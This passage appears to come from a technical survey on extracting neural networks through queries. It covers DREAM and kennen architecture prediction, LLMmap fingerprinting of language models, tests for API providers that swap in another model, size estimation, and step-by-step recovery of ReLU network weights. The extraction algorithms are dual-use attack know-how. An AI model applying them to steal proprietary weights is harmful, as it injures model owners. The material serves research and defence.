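The first term is high when Dʲ recognises features from its own domain, and the second when it rejects features from the others. Training the generator lowers V_j, which makes the domains harder to tell apart. The generator could achieve this by producing the same features for every network, but those features would be useless for predicting attributes. DREAM therefore trains the generator together with classifiers that predict attributes from the features, and adds the classifiers' errors, multiplied by a constant λ, to the generator's loss. λ sets the balance between hiding the domain and preserving the attributes.

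The researchers tested DREAM on two groups of datasets. PACS supplied 1,670 photographs, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches of the same seven classes, such as dogs and houses. MEDU consists of four collections of handwritten digits. For each domain (a picture style or digit collection), they trained thousands of small convolutional networks that varied in nine attributes, eight from the kennen experiments plus batch normalisation. Each test used one domain for the targets and the rest for training the metamodel. The version of kennen used for comparison took ordinary pictures as queries and learned from all the training domains without distinguishing between them.

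| Targets trained on | Chance | kennen | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.8 | 47.5 | 52.4 |
| Cartoons | 39.8 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Sketches | 39.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| MNIST digits | 39.8 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| EMNIST digits | 39.8 | 50.1 | 56.9 |
| DIDA digits | 39.8 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| USPS digits | 39.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 |

DREAM beat kennen by three to eight points in all seven tests, and it also beat four existing methods for handling unfamiliar domains. Its predictions are still weak, closing 14% to 28% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. Kennen closed about two-thirds of that gap when the target's training data were known.

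Some attributes are easier to predict than others when the domain changes. DREAM detected batch normalisation 91.0% of the time on EMNIST and 72.5% on sketches, but was never more than 45% accurate on the number of convolutional layers, where guessing gives 33.3%. It detected dropout 56% to 65% of the time, compared with about 95% for kennen on MNIST. Dropout may have been harder to detect because these networks switched off only a tenth of their neurons, which probably affects their outputs less.

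The PACS targets were also poor classifiers. According to figures in the first version of *DREAM*, they typically classified only about 60% of pictures correctly, whereas Oh and colleagues discarded any network below 98% accuracy. It is unclear whether DREAM would work as well on networks accurate enough to sell.

The 2024 extended version of *DREAM* tests larger changes. When the attacker's pictures lacked two of the target's seven classes, average accuracy on networks trained on sketches fell only from 51.5% to 50.0%. For targets trained on CIFAR, a set of tiny photographs with many more classes, DREAM scored 54.6% and kennen 48.2%. Increasing the meta-training set from 1,000 to 5,000 networks did not consistently improve accuracy, although kennen's accuracy on MNIST was still rising at 5,000. This suggests that accuracy is limited by a lack of varied domains rather than a lack of networks.

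The same version also covers vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The targets were trained on sketches, and the meta-training networks on photographs and cartoons. Averaged over eight attributes, DREAM was right 47.2% of the time, kennen 42.1% and guessing 27.9%. DREAM identified the patch size 54.7% of the time from four options, the batch size 61.1% of the time from three, and the number of transformer layers only 20.4% of the time from nine. All these transformers were small, with at most ten layers. The metamodel had learned only from transformers, so an attacker would need to know the type of network in advance.

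Even a rough description of the target may be useful. *DREAM* compares substitute models trained to copy a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate. A substitute with the target's true architecture reached 68.5%, one with the architecture that DREAM predicted reached 62.8%, and one with a random architecture reached 45.9%. The benefit is much larger than the one Oh and colleagues found for adversarial images. But *DREAM* reports only one figure for each kind of architecture, so an unlucky random choice could explain part of the gap.

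### Recognising a known language model

DREAM takes about 45 days on one graphics processor to train 13,000 small networks for PACS. Nobody could train thousands of large language models for the same purpose, but a classifier can learn from the many that companies have released or rent out. It then identifies which known model the target is instead of predicting the target's settings.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it for its name, but *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found this unreliable. Few models can name themselves, and most of those give only their family. Some give a competitor's name, usually because their training data included text generated by the competitor's model. For example, SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3. An application's developer can also instruct the model to give a false name.

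Their tool, LLMmap, works much like kennen-o, sending a fixed set of queries and using a trained classifier to read the replies. The main difficulty is that the same language model can give very different replies in different applications, because developers add hidden instructions, supply documents, or change how randomly the model picks its words. A good query therefore has to distinguish between models while drawing similar replies from the same model across applications. Ateniese, who helped develop LLMmap, had also worked on the 2013 metamodel for detecting training data.

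The researchers collected about 50 candidate queries and used a search procedure to choose eight that work well together. One asks who created the model, which is useful even when the answer is false, because different models tend to give different false answers. Others make harmful requests, since models phrase their refusals differently, or ask questions such as whether climate change is real. To train the classifier, they put each of 42 models into 75 simulated applications and recorded the replies. They then tested it on applications whose hidden instructions and settings were not in the training data.

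LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% of the time with three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it sometimes confused with Smaug, a model another company made by training Llama-3-70B further.

Like kennen, this classifier cannot output "none of these". Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second version that turns the replies into a list of numbers, called a signature, and finds the closest match in a database. Users can add a new model's signature without retraining the tool. This version was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on and 81% for models known only from the database. An extra classifier detected with about 82% accuracy whether a model was missing from the database.

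If LLMmap matches the target to an openly available model, the attacker can look up its architecture and download its weights, which is more than any metamodel could provide. If the match is a closed model, the attacker learns its name but nothing about its structure. If the database does not contain the model, LLMmap can at best report that it is unfamiliar.

### Checking that a service runs the model it names

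Customers also have a reason to identify models, since a provider could charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They then used LLMmap to check eight models on each of three services.

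In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. The "GPT-5" offered by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. To check the method, the researchers set up six services of their own, three of them dishonest. LLMmap classified these correctly 96% of the time and raised false alarms in 3% of checks on the honest ones.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a match is evidence of which model is running, not proof, so the 11 mismatches don't prove fraud. Two of them point to a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a switch that a dishonest seller would have little reason to make. The controlled test also used models that LLMmap could recognise. If a seller used a model missing from the database, LLMmap might detect the mismatch but would name the wrong substitute.

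Another kind of test checks whether a service's replies look like those of the advertised model, without trying to identify the model actually running. *Model Equality Testing* compares a sample of the service's replies with a sample from the genuine model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a study that used such a comparison and found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave replies measurably different from those of the original weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply per prompt and works with natural queries, which makes the test harder for a provider to spot. Dishonest providers can also hide a substitute model by randomly mixing its replies with those of the real one, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out.

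*API-TAIL* (2026) tackles this mixing, along with the opposite problem that honest providers also change a model's replies. They choose different temperatures (the setting for how randomly the model picks words), discourage repetition, or add hidden instructions. The test requires a copy of the advertised model. For each token in a reply, the copy gives the probability it would have assigned to that token, and the tester calculates how surprising the choice was. If sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ the average surprise the copy would expect there and σₜ² its variance, the score of the whole reply is

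$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Replies from the advertised model should score near zero. An honest provider's unusual settings shift all the scores together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. If the provider has substituted another model, some replies still stand out after this adjustment. The tester counts the replies that score above 3 and flags a substitution if there are more than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

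The researchers tested this on 26 honest services running two open models, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated providers that secretly answered a tenth of requests with another model. With 200 requests, API-TAIL caught at least 69% of these dishonest providers in 13 of 16 setups. Two earlier tests, including the rank-based one, caught none when the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same legitimate variation.

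API-TAIL failed when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform at ordinary reply lengths. It never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The method also can't check a service that claims to run a closed model such as GPT-5, because the tester needs the advertised model's weights.

### Estimating the size of an unknown model

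None of these tests can describe a model that nobody has catalogued. Li points out that LLMmap can identify a known model but can't estimate the size of an unknown one. Two methods from 2026 estimate the number of parameters from text alone, without the logits that width recovery needs. Both rely on the fact that larger models can memorise more.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests how well a model has memorized 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Almost every language model was trained on these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. The method prompts the model with fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word. It records accuracy for each text and fragment length, both raw and after subtracting the model's accuracy on four obscure texts, which gives 444 numbers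 per model.

A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted combination of these numbers that varies most between models. Nikolić calls the result z and fits a curve to 19 open models of known size:

$$\text{size in billions} \approx 41.18\,e^{0.62z}.$$

Each extra unit of z therefore multiplies the estimated size by about 1.86. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two.

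Those 19 models are all dense, so they use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, Nikolić aims only for a lower bound, which is either half of the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats at recall, whichever is greater.

The lower bound held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić argues that such a model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but the curve put WizardLM-2-8x22B at 302 billion parameters when it has 176 billion. The bound held for this model only because it is half the curve's estimate, or 151 billion.

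For closed models, Nikolić obtained lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The equal bounds don't imply that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are the same size, because the true sizes could be far above them. The bounds also depend on the provider not having trained the model to suppress famous texts, which would make it look smaller.

Li instead uses obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions, which a model has to store because it can't work them out by reasoning. Li calibrated 1,400 questions on 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In a similar leave-one-out test, 72% of estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. These estimates are less accurate than Nikolić's, but Li's sample is larger and much more varied, and it includes mixtures of experts. Li's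 results may therefore better indicate the error to expect for an unknown model.

Li puts the 90% margin of error at about a factor of three, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters means a range of roughly 100 to 900 billion. Refusals add to the uncertainty, because refusing to answer a question scores the same as lacking the knowledge to answer it. Li therefore also treats the estimates for models with heavy safety training as lower bounds.

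## Recovering ReLU networks from the boundaries of their linear regions

Metamodels predict a network's architecture from statistical patterns in its outputs. If the black-box network uses ReLU and returns exact scores, an attacker can often calculate both the architecture and the weights. This works because each neuron puts a sharp bend in the output, and the bend's position and size depend on that neuron's weights.

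### Flat pieces and the bends between them

A ReLU neuron is on when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is positive, and off otherwise. For all inputs that turn on the same neurons, the network's output is a single linear function of the input, because the rest of the calculation only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Such a set of inputs is a linear region, and a ReLU network divides the whole input space into these regions.

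At the edge of a region, some neuron's total passes through zero. The slope of the output changes there because that neuron's contribution appears or disappears. An input where a neuron's total is zero is called a critical point, and a neuron's critical points together form its boundary.

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1).$$

At (1, 0) the neuron's total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so this is a critical point. On one side of the boundary, the neuron is off and f is zero. On the other side, f = 3x₁ + 6x₂ − 3, so crossing to that side changes the slope from (0, 0) to (3, 6).

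Someone who doesn't know the formula can measure this change with ordinary queries. The outputs at (1.1, 0), (1.2, 0) and (1.1, 0.1) are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, and raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.6, so the slopes are 3 and 6. Estimating slopes from nearby outputs is called the method of finite differences.

The jump (3, 6) is the incoming weights (1, 2) multiplied by the outgoing weight 3. From the jump, the attacker can infer that the incoming weights are in the ratio 1:2. Their size can't be recovered because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, so the attacker can call them 1 and 2. Since the total is zero at (1, 0), the bias must satisfy 1·1 + 2·0 + b = 0, so b = −1. The attacker now has the neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to one unknown multiplier.

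Close to this critical point, the other neurons stay either on or off, so their contributions to the slope are the same on both sides and cancel out of the difference.

However, the jump does not show which side of the boundary is the "on" side. The neuron 3·ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) has the same boundary but is on where the original is off. Its slope goes from (−3, −6) to zero, again a change of (3, 6). A single neuron is off on the side where the output is flat, but in a larger network the other neurons' slopes hide this. Recovering the sign therefore takes a separate step.

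### One hidden layer, using gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof. They were concerned about services that explain their predictions by showing which parts of an input mattered most. The simplest such explanation is the gradient, which lists the slope of the output with respect to each input number. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the model.

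Their algorithm recovers networks with one hidden layer and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\text{ReLU}(A_i \cdot x),$$

where Aᵢ lists the incoming weights of neuron i and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. The algorithm takes the number of neurons, h, as given. It also assumes that no neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the others', which is possible only if there are at most as many neurons as inputs.

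The algorithm draws a random straight line through the input space and queries the gradient at points along it. If two points have different gradients, at least one boundary lies between them. Binary search narrows the gap between the points until it probably contains only one boundary. The difference between the two gradients is then wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. The algorithm continues along the line until it has found all h neurons. Milli and colleagues note that this resembles Baum's method for threshold networks.

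To find the signs, the algorithm includes each neuron twice, once with each sign, and gives each copy an unknown multiplier. The copy with the wrong sign must have a multiplier of zero. With h neurons, the output is linear in the 2h multipliers, so 2h suitable outputs determine them. The algorithm uses h points from one linear region and their mirror images, which have the sign of every input number reversed. Without biases, every neuron that is on at a point is off at its mirror image, which makes the equations solvable.

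The search can fail if two boundaries cross the line very close together or one crosses it very far away. Milli and colleagues bound the probability of each. They prove that O(h log(h/δ)) queries are enough to recover the function exactly with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the algorithm reports when it has failed. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons and does not depend on the number of inputs d, because each gradient supplies d numbers. If the service returns only outputs, the attacker can estimate each gradient by changing the inputs one at a time, which multiplies the bound by d.

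In the paper's experiments, the researchers instead trained substitute models to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. For a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits, the substitute reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. For two larger networks that classified small photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference.

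### One hidden layer, using outputs alone

Jagielski and colleagues made this kind of recovery work in practice without access to gradients. Their attack sends ordinary inputs, reads the logits as 64-bit numbers, and estimates every slope by finite differences. It assumes that the hidden layer is narrower than the input.

The attack also searches along a random line, but it finds each bend much faster than binary search, which gains only one bit of precision per query. Suppose the output along part of the line is 0 at t = 0, with slope 1, and 22 at t = 10, with slope 3. If there is only one bend between these points, it must be where the lines y = t and y = 3t − 8 meet, at t = 4, with an output of 4. The attacker checks this with one more query. If the output is 4, the attacker has found the bend to at least 20 bits of precision with five queries. If it isn't, there are several bends in the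 interval, and the attacker divides it and tries again.

At each critical point, the attack measures how much the slope changes along each input direction. This gives the relative sizes of the weights but not their signs, because moving in the positive direction may switch the neuron either on or off. The attack therefore also measures the change along two directions at once. For the neuron above, the changes are 3 along x₁, 6 along x₂ and 9 along both. If the second weight were −2 instead of 2, the change along both would be 3, because the contributions would partly cancel.

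The attacker still needs each neuron's sign, which determines the side of the boundary where the neuron is on. To find it, the attacker calculates an input at which every hidden neuron's total is zero, then a direction in which only one neuron's total changes. Moving one way along that direction changes the output, while moving the other way doesn't, because the neuron is off. This step is why the hidden layer must be narrower than the input. With more neurons than inputs, the attacker generally can't change one neuron's total without changing others. The attacker then solves linear equations for the outgoing weights, using outputs already collected.

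On MNIST classifiers with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, the attack used about twelve queries per parameter, or roughly 150,000 in total for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest. The copies of the smaller networks gave the same labels as the originals on all 10,000 test images, and copies of the largest differed on about two. The average error in the first layer's weights was about a millionth.

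A few errors were worse than these averages suggest. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a wrong weight leads to a wrong bias, which affects the neuron's output for every picture. In the worst example, the copy of a network with 128 neurons agreed with the original only 80% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues raised agreement to 99.75% by keeping the recovered weights of the first layer and using gradient descent to adjust that layer's biases and retrain the output layer. In a comparison of methods, Carlini and colleagues reported that the worst weight this attack recovered from a network with 32 hidden neurons was off by about 0.3, even though copies of networks that size had matched every label.

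Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, later removed the limit on width for networks with one hidden layer. They observed that a neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear function, since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. The worked neuron, for example, satisfies

$$3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(-x_1 - 2x_2 + 1) + 3(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1).$$

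The attacker can pick each sign arbitrarily and correct any wrong choices by adding one linear function of the input. The copy then matches the original on every input, although it has a direct connection from input to output that the original lacks. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, doesn't need to know the number of neurons in advance, and works for all one-hidden-layer networks except a set of probability zero.

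### How the boundaries of deeper neurons bend

Jagielski and colleagues gave three reasons why their attack doesn't extend to deeper networks. A line through the input space crosses boundaries from every layer, and a single critical point doesn't show which layer it came from. The attacker can't directly set the inputs of a deeper neuron, because they are other neurons' outputs. Small errors in the recovered weights of the first layer lead to larger ones in the second.

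Rolnick and Körding overcame the first two problems by following each boundary over a distance instead of examining it at one point. These boundaries are the folds in Phuong and Lampert's proof. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a hyperplane, an infinite flat surface (a straight line with two inputs). A deeper neuron's boundary can bend where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, because the deeper neuron's total is linear only while no earlier neuron switches on or off.

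Suppose two neurons in the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), so their boundaries are the vertical and horizontal axes. One of the second-layer neurons has the total

$$z = h_1 + 2h_2 - 2.$$

To the left of the vertical axis, h₁ is zero, so the boundary z = 0 is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where both first-layer neurons are on, the boundary is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, which slopes down from (0, 1) to (2, 0). Below the horizontal axis, h₂ is zero and the boundary runs straight down at x₁ = 2. The second-layer boundary bends once at each axis, while the axes, which are the first-layer boundaries, stay straight.

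Rolnick and Körding's Theorem 1 states that in a fully connected ReLU network, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends therefore belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. Someone with a complete map of the boundaries can use this to sort the neurons into layers without knowing the number of layers or their widths in advance.

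The theorem applies to all networks that satisfy what Rolnick and Körding call the Linear Regions Assumption, except for a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in it. The assumption is that neighbouring regions with different neurons switched on never share the same linear function, so the slope of the output changes at every boundary. It fails if, for instance, a whole layer is off for some inputs, because the earlier neurons then have no effect on the output.

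Theorem 2 also requires that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. The boundaries then determine the full architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to the order of the neurons and their scales. Again, there may be exceptions, but they have probability zero.

The size of a bend gives the weight. In the example, the second-layer boundary is horizontal on the left of the vertical axis, so the gradient of z there points along (0, 1). On the right, it points along (1, 2). An attacker can measure these directions but not the gradients' lengths. But crossing the vertical axis switches only h₁, which depends only on x₁, so the second component of the gradient stays the same. If the attacker takes the gradient on the left to be (0, 1), the gradient on the right must be (½, 1), and the weight from h₁ is ½. Crossing the horizontal axis changes only the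 second component, from 1 to 0, so the weight from h₂ is 1. The boundary passes through (0, 1), so z must be zero there, which makes the bias −1. The attacker has found ½h₁ + h₂ − 1, which is the true z divided by 2.

The attacker can use the same bends to tell which side of each first-layer boundary is the "on" side. To the left of the vertical axis, the gradient has no x₁ component, so h₁ contributes nothing and must be off. With more neurons, each region's gradient combines many contributions that can't be seen individually, so the attacker solves a system of linear equations for the unknown signs. Every region supplies one equation for each input coordinate, so there are usually far more equations than needed.

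### The recovery algorithm

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the boundaries are known, but an attacker has to find them. Rolnick and Körding give an algorithm that finds them by querying the network, and they prove in Theorem 3 that it works whenever the conditions of Theorem 2 hold.

1. **Find points on boundaries.** The algorithm draws long line segments through the input space, far from the origin, where boundaries tend to be further apart. Along each segment it keeps an ordered list of points and compares the slopes between neighbouring ones. If the slope is the same on both sides of a point, it drops the point. Otherwise it adds two more points nearby. The list closes in on the places where the slope changes.

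2. **Fit a flat surface at each point.** Around each boundary point, the algorithm draws many short segments, finds where they cross the same boundary, and fits a hyperplane through the crossings by linear regression.

3. **Test which surfaces extend everywhere.** It then picks distant points on each hyperplane and checks whether the output also bends there. If it always does, the boundary is a complete hyperplane and belongs to the first layer. The number of different complete hyperplanes is the width of that layer, and their equations give its weights and biases up to scale and sign. The algorithm saves the remaining boundary points for later layers.

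4. **Follow the other boundaries.** From a saved point, the algorithm moves along the local hyperplane. The layers it has already recovered predict where the next crossing with a known boundary should be, which takes no queries. Queries then check whether the boundary being followed really reaches that place. If it does, the algorithm fits a new hyperplane on the far side and continues. If it doesn't, the boundary must have bent earlier, at a neuron the algorithm hasn't found yet, so it belongs to a deeper layer and has to wait.

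5. **Turn bends into weights.** Once a boundary has crossed the boundaries of all the neurons in the layer before it, its bends give the neuron's incoming weights. They also settle the signs of the previous layer. The algorithm then repeats steps 4 and 5 for the next layer.

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm assumes only that the network is fully connected and uses ReLU, and it recovers the number of layers and their widths. Equation solving needs the number of layers and their widths in advance, and kennen can only choose a number of layers from a fixed list.

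Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries needed to recover the first layer to be proportional to the number of inputs, times the total number of neurons, times the logarithm of the first layer's width. The logarithm is the number of random lines needed, which grows slowly because a long line has a fair chance of crossing any given hyperplane. Each line crosses a number of boundaries roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. For deeper layers, the number of queries depends on how the boundaries intersect.

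### What the experiments recovered

The theorems apply to any depth, but in their experiments Rolnick and Körding recovered only the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers, and the second layer of two-hidden-layer networks. Every hidden layer other than the one they were studying had only 10 neurons.

The researchers used three kinds of network: ten-input networks with random weights, ten-input networks trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points, and 784-input networks trained to classify MNIST digits. To compare recovered and true weights, they matched up the neurons and scaled each neuron's incoming weight vector to the same length. This removed differences in neuron order and scale, which can't be determined from outputs.

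The algorithm recovered the first-layer weights and biases very accurately in both trained and untrained networks, and the number of queries grew in proportion to the layer's width. But the researchers stopped each of these runs once the algorithm had found the desired number of neurons, so the runs don't show whether it could tell on its own that it had found them all. The researchers also report no test in which it had to work out the number of layers.

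The algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights in the second layer but recovered the rest correctly. These results are averages over only four runs.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on two small networks when they developed their own attack. It recovered a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons, with every weight accurate to within about 0.0002, but it needed about four million queries, many times more than their attack. It failed in all ten attempts on a network whose hidden layers had 20 neurons each. They also point out that the implementation never went beyond the second layer, so only the proof supports the claim that the method works at any depth.

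Daniely and Granot give a stronger guarantee for networks with two hidden layers, because their algorithm provably runs in polynomial time. The algorithm requires the first layer to be no wider than the input. It also requires that a small change in any one first-layer output always changes the final output, which holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. Many practical networks get narrower from layer to layer and would not qualify.

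### Boundaries that never meet or never show

If the boundaries of two connected neurons never cross, there is no bend from which to calculate the weight between them. Sometimes the weight really has no effect. Consider a second-layer neuron that computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(-x_1) + w\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1\big)$$

with w negative or zero. For positive x₁, the first term is zero and the second can't be positive, so the neuron is off. For negative x₁, the second term is zero. The output is therefore the same for w = −1 and w = −100, and no number of queries could tell them apart. The neuron's boundary is at x₁ = −1 and never meets the boundary at x₁ = 0.

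Rolnick and Körding list three other ways in which two boundaries can fail to meet. For example, the later neuron may be on whenever the earlier one is. In these cases, whether the outputs determine the weight depends on the rest of the network. Even when they do, the algorithm does not recover it.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random networks have such undetermined weights. For each of 5,000 networks of a given shape, they counted the independent ways small weight changes could alter the outputs. If a network has the highest possible count, rescaling is the only way to vary its weights continuously without changing its outputs. The table gives the percentage of networks that reached this count when the input was as wide as the hidden layers.

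| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 48 | 66 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

These figures may be too low, because the count used a limited sample of inputs and could have missed some changes. They also treat a network with one undetermined weight the same as one with hundreds, though an attacker might be satisfied with recovering all but one. Still, complete recovery seems to be unusual for narrow networks with five hidden layers, whatever the method. Widening the hidden layers doesn't necessarily help. With the input fixed at five numbers, the percentage fell slightly as the layers widened.

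A boundary can also be hidden because later neurons are off. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove a result about typical networks with two hidden layers. If at least one second-layer neuron is on somewhere along a first-layer boundary, every typical network with the same architecture and outputs must also have that boundary. This guarantee doesn't hold if all the second-layer neurons are off along the whole boundary. They also construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers, taken alone, has unique weights but the whole network doesn't, so checking uniqueness two layers at a time isn't enough.

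In the worst case, a boundary can affect the output but be almost impossible to find. Jagielski and colleagues describe a network that uses three first-layer neurons to check whether one pixel's brightness is in a narrow range. Four such groups can feed a second-layer neuron that switches on only when all four pixels are in their ranges. If each pixel has 256 possible values, the output is zero for all but one in 4.3 billion combinations, and an attacker may have to try nearly all of them to find a nonzero output. This network is artificial, but it shows why any efficient recovery method has to make assumptions about its target.

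Less extreme cases can also cause problems. A deeper neuron's boundary may be a small closed surface, which random lines are likely to miss, or it may have separate pieces that the algorithm would have to recognise as belonging to the same neuron. Rolnick and Körding consider both cases relatively rare, and their algorithm does not handle boundaries in separate pieces.

### Pooling, convolution and noise

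The algorithm fails on networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers. The slope of the output changes whenever a different number becomes the largest, so the map contains extra boundaries that don't belong to any neuron. Many image classifiers use max-pooling, including about half the networks in MNIST-NETS.

The algorithm can in principle recover convolutional layers without pooling, but inefficiently. It doesn't use the fact that a convolutional filter has the same weights at every position in the image, so it treats each position as a separate neuron and recovers the same few weights repeatedly. Networks with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, need a modified version that works backwards through the layers, because each bend depends on several paths.

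All these methods also depend on very precise outputs. A slope estimate divides the difference between two nearby outputs by the distance between the inputs, which magnifies any error. If the inputs are 0.001 apart and each output may be off by 0.00001, the slope may be off by 0.02. Moving the inputs further apart reduces this error but makes it more likely that another boundary lies between them.

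A provider can therefore block the algorithm by adding noise to the outputs, as Rolnick and Körding acknowledge. Jagielski and colleagues say the same of their own attack, which also fails if the service omits some scores or returns only a label. Metamodels tolerate such changes much better. One of them, kennen-o, still worked well when given only a ranking of the classes, which has no slopes to measure.

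## Exact cryptanalytic extraction of ReLU networks

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues published an attack based on code-breaking. It uses the same bends in the output as Rolnick and Körding's algorithm but needs far fewer queries, and it recovers some networks' weights almost as precisely as a computer can store them.

### The weights as a secret key

A cipher scrambles messages using a public procedure and a secret key. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees their scrambled versions and tries to work out the key. Carlini and colleagues argue that extracting a network is the same kind of problem. The architecture is the public procedure, the weights and biases are the key, and each query is a chosen message.

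A block cipher passes a message through a series of rounds, each with a linear and a nonlinear step, much like the layers of a neural network. Differential cryptanalysis, a standard attack on ciphers, encrypts pairs of messages that differ slightly and studies how the difference changes from round to round. Carlini and colleagues apply the same approach to pairs of network inputs.

Cipher designers make sure that even a one-bit change in the message has large, irregular effects. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a ReLU network lacks this protection, because its output changes in proportion to the input within each linear region. Carlini and colleagues think it would be very surprising if networks resisted chosen-plaintext attacks by accident, since cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that do.

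In other ways, networks are harder to attack than ciphers. Cryptographers may consider a cipher broken if someone can distinguish its output from random noise, but extracting a network means finding its actual parameters. Networks also use rounded numbers instead of the exact arithmetic of ciphers, and the rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

### Assumptions and the measure of success

The attack requires a known architecture, the ability to submit any numbers as input, and complete outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that the output is a single number and that every activation function is ReLU. The single-output assumption does not limit the attack, because an attacker can ignore the other outputs. Carlini and colleagues regard only the ReLU assumption as fundamental, since smooth activation functions produce no sharp bends. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add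 that the bends remain visible after softmax, so the attack can use probabilities instead of logits.

Carlini and colleagues measure success by (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, which requires the copy's output to be within ε of the original's on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs in a set S. When δ is 0, ε is the largest error in S. When δ is 10⁻⁹, the error may exceed ε for one input in a billion. The researchers estimated ε for δ = 10⁻⁹ by comparing outputs on a billion random inputs. Sampling can't establish the worst case, so they matched the neurons and scales of the two networks and calculated how much the remaining weight differences could change the output. S must be bounded, because even a tiny weight error can cause a huge output error if the input is large enough.

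For some networks, the matching failed even though the outputs agreed almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues suspected that these networks had symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, and Grigsby and colleagues later described several such symmetries.

### Finding a neuron's signature

The attack by Carlini and colleagues searches random lines through the input space for critical points, where the output bends. Like Jagielski and colleagues, they find a bend by calculating where two straight stretches of the output would meet. Once the attack has recovered some layers, it can calculate where those layers' neurons bend the output along a new line, and it queries only the stretches between those points.

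At a critical point x, the attacker picks a direction Δ and a small step s, and calculates the second difference

$$D(\Delta) = f(x + s\Delta) + f(x - s\Delta) - 2f(x).$$

This is zero wherever the output is a straight line. At a critical point only one neuron switches, so the contributions of all the others cancel. For a first-layer neuron with incoming weights w, what remains is

$$D(\Delta) = s\,c\,|w \cdot \Delta|,$$

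where c is an unknown constant that depends on how strongly the neuron affects the output. Measuring along each input direction gives the relative sizes of the weights, and measuring along two directions at once shows whether their signs agree, as in the attack of Jagielski and colleagues.

In deeper layers, the attacker can't change one incoming number at a time, so the attack moves the input in many random directions and uses the layers already recovered to calculate how each move changes the numbers entering the target layer. Each direction gives one equation for a neuron's weights, and enough equations determine them up to scale.

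### Discarding points from other layers

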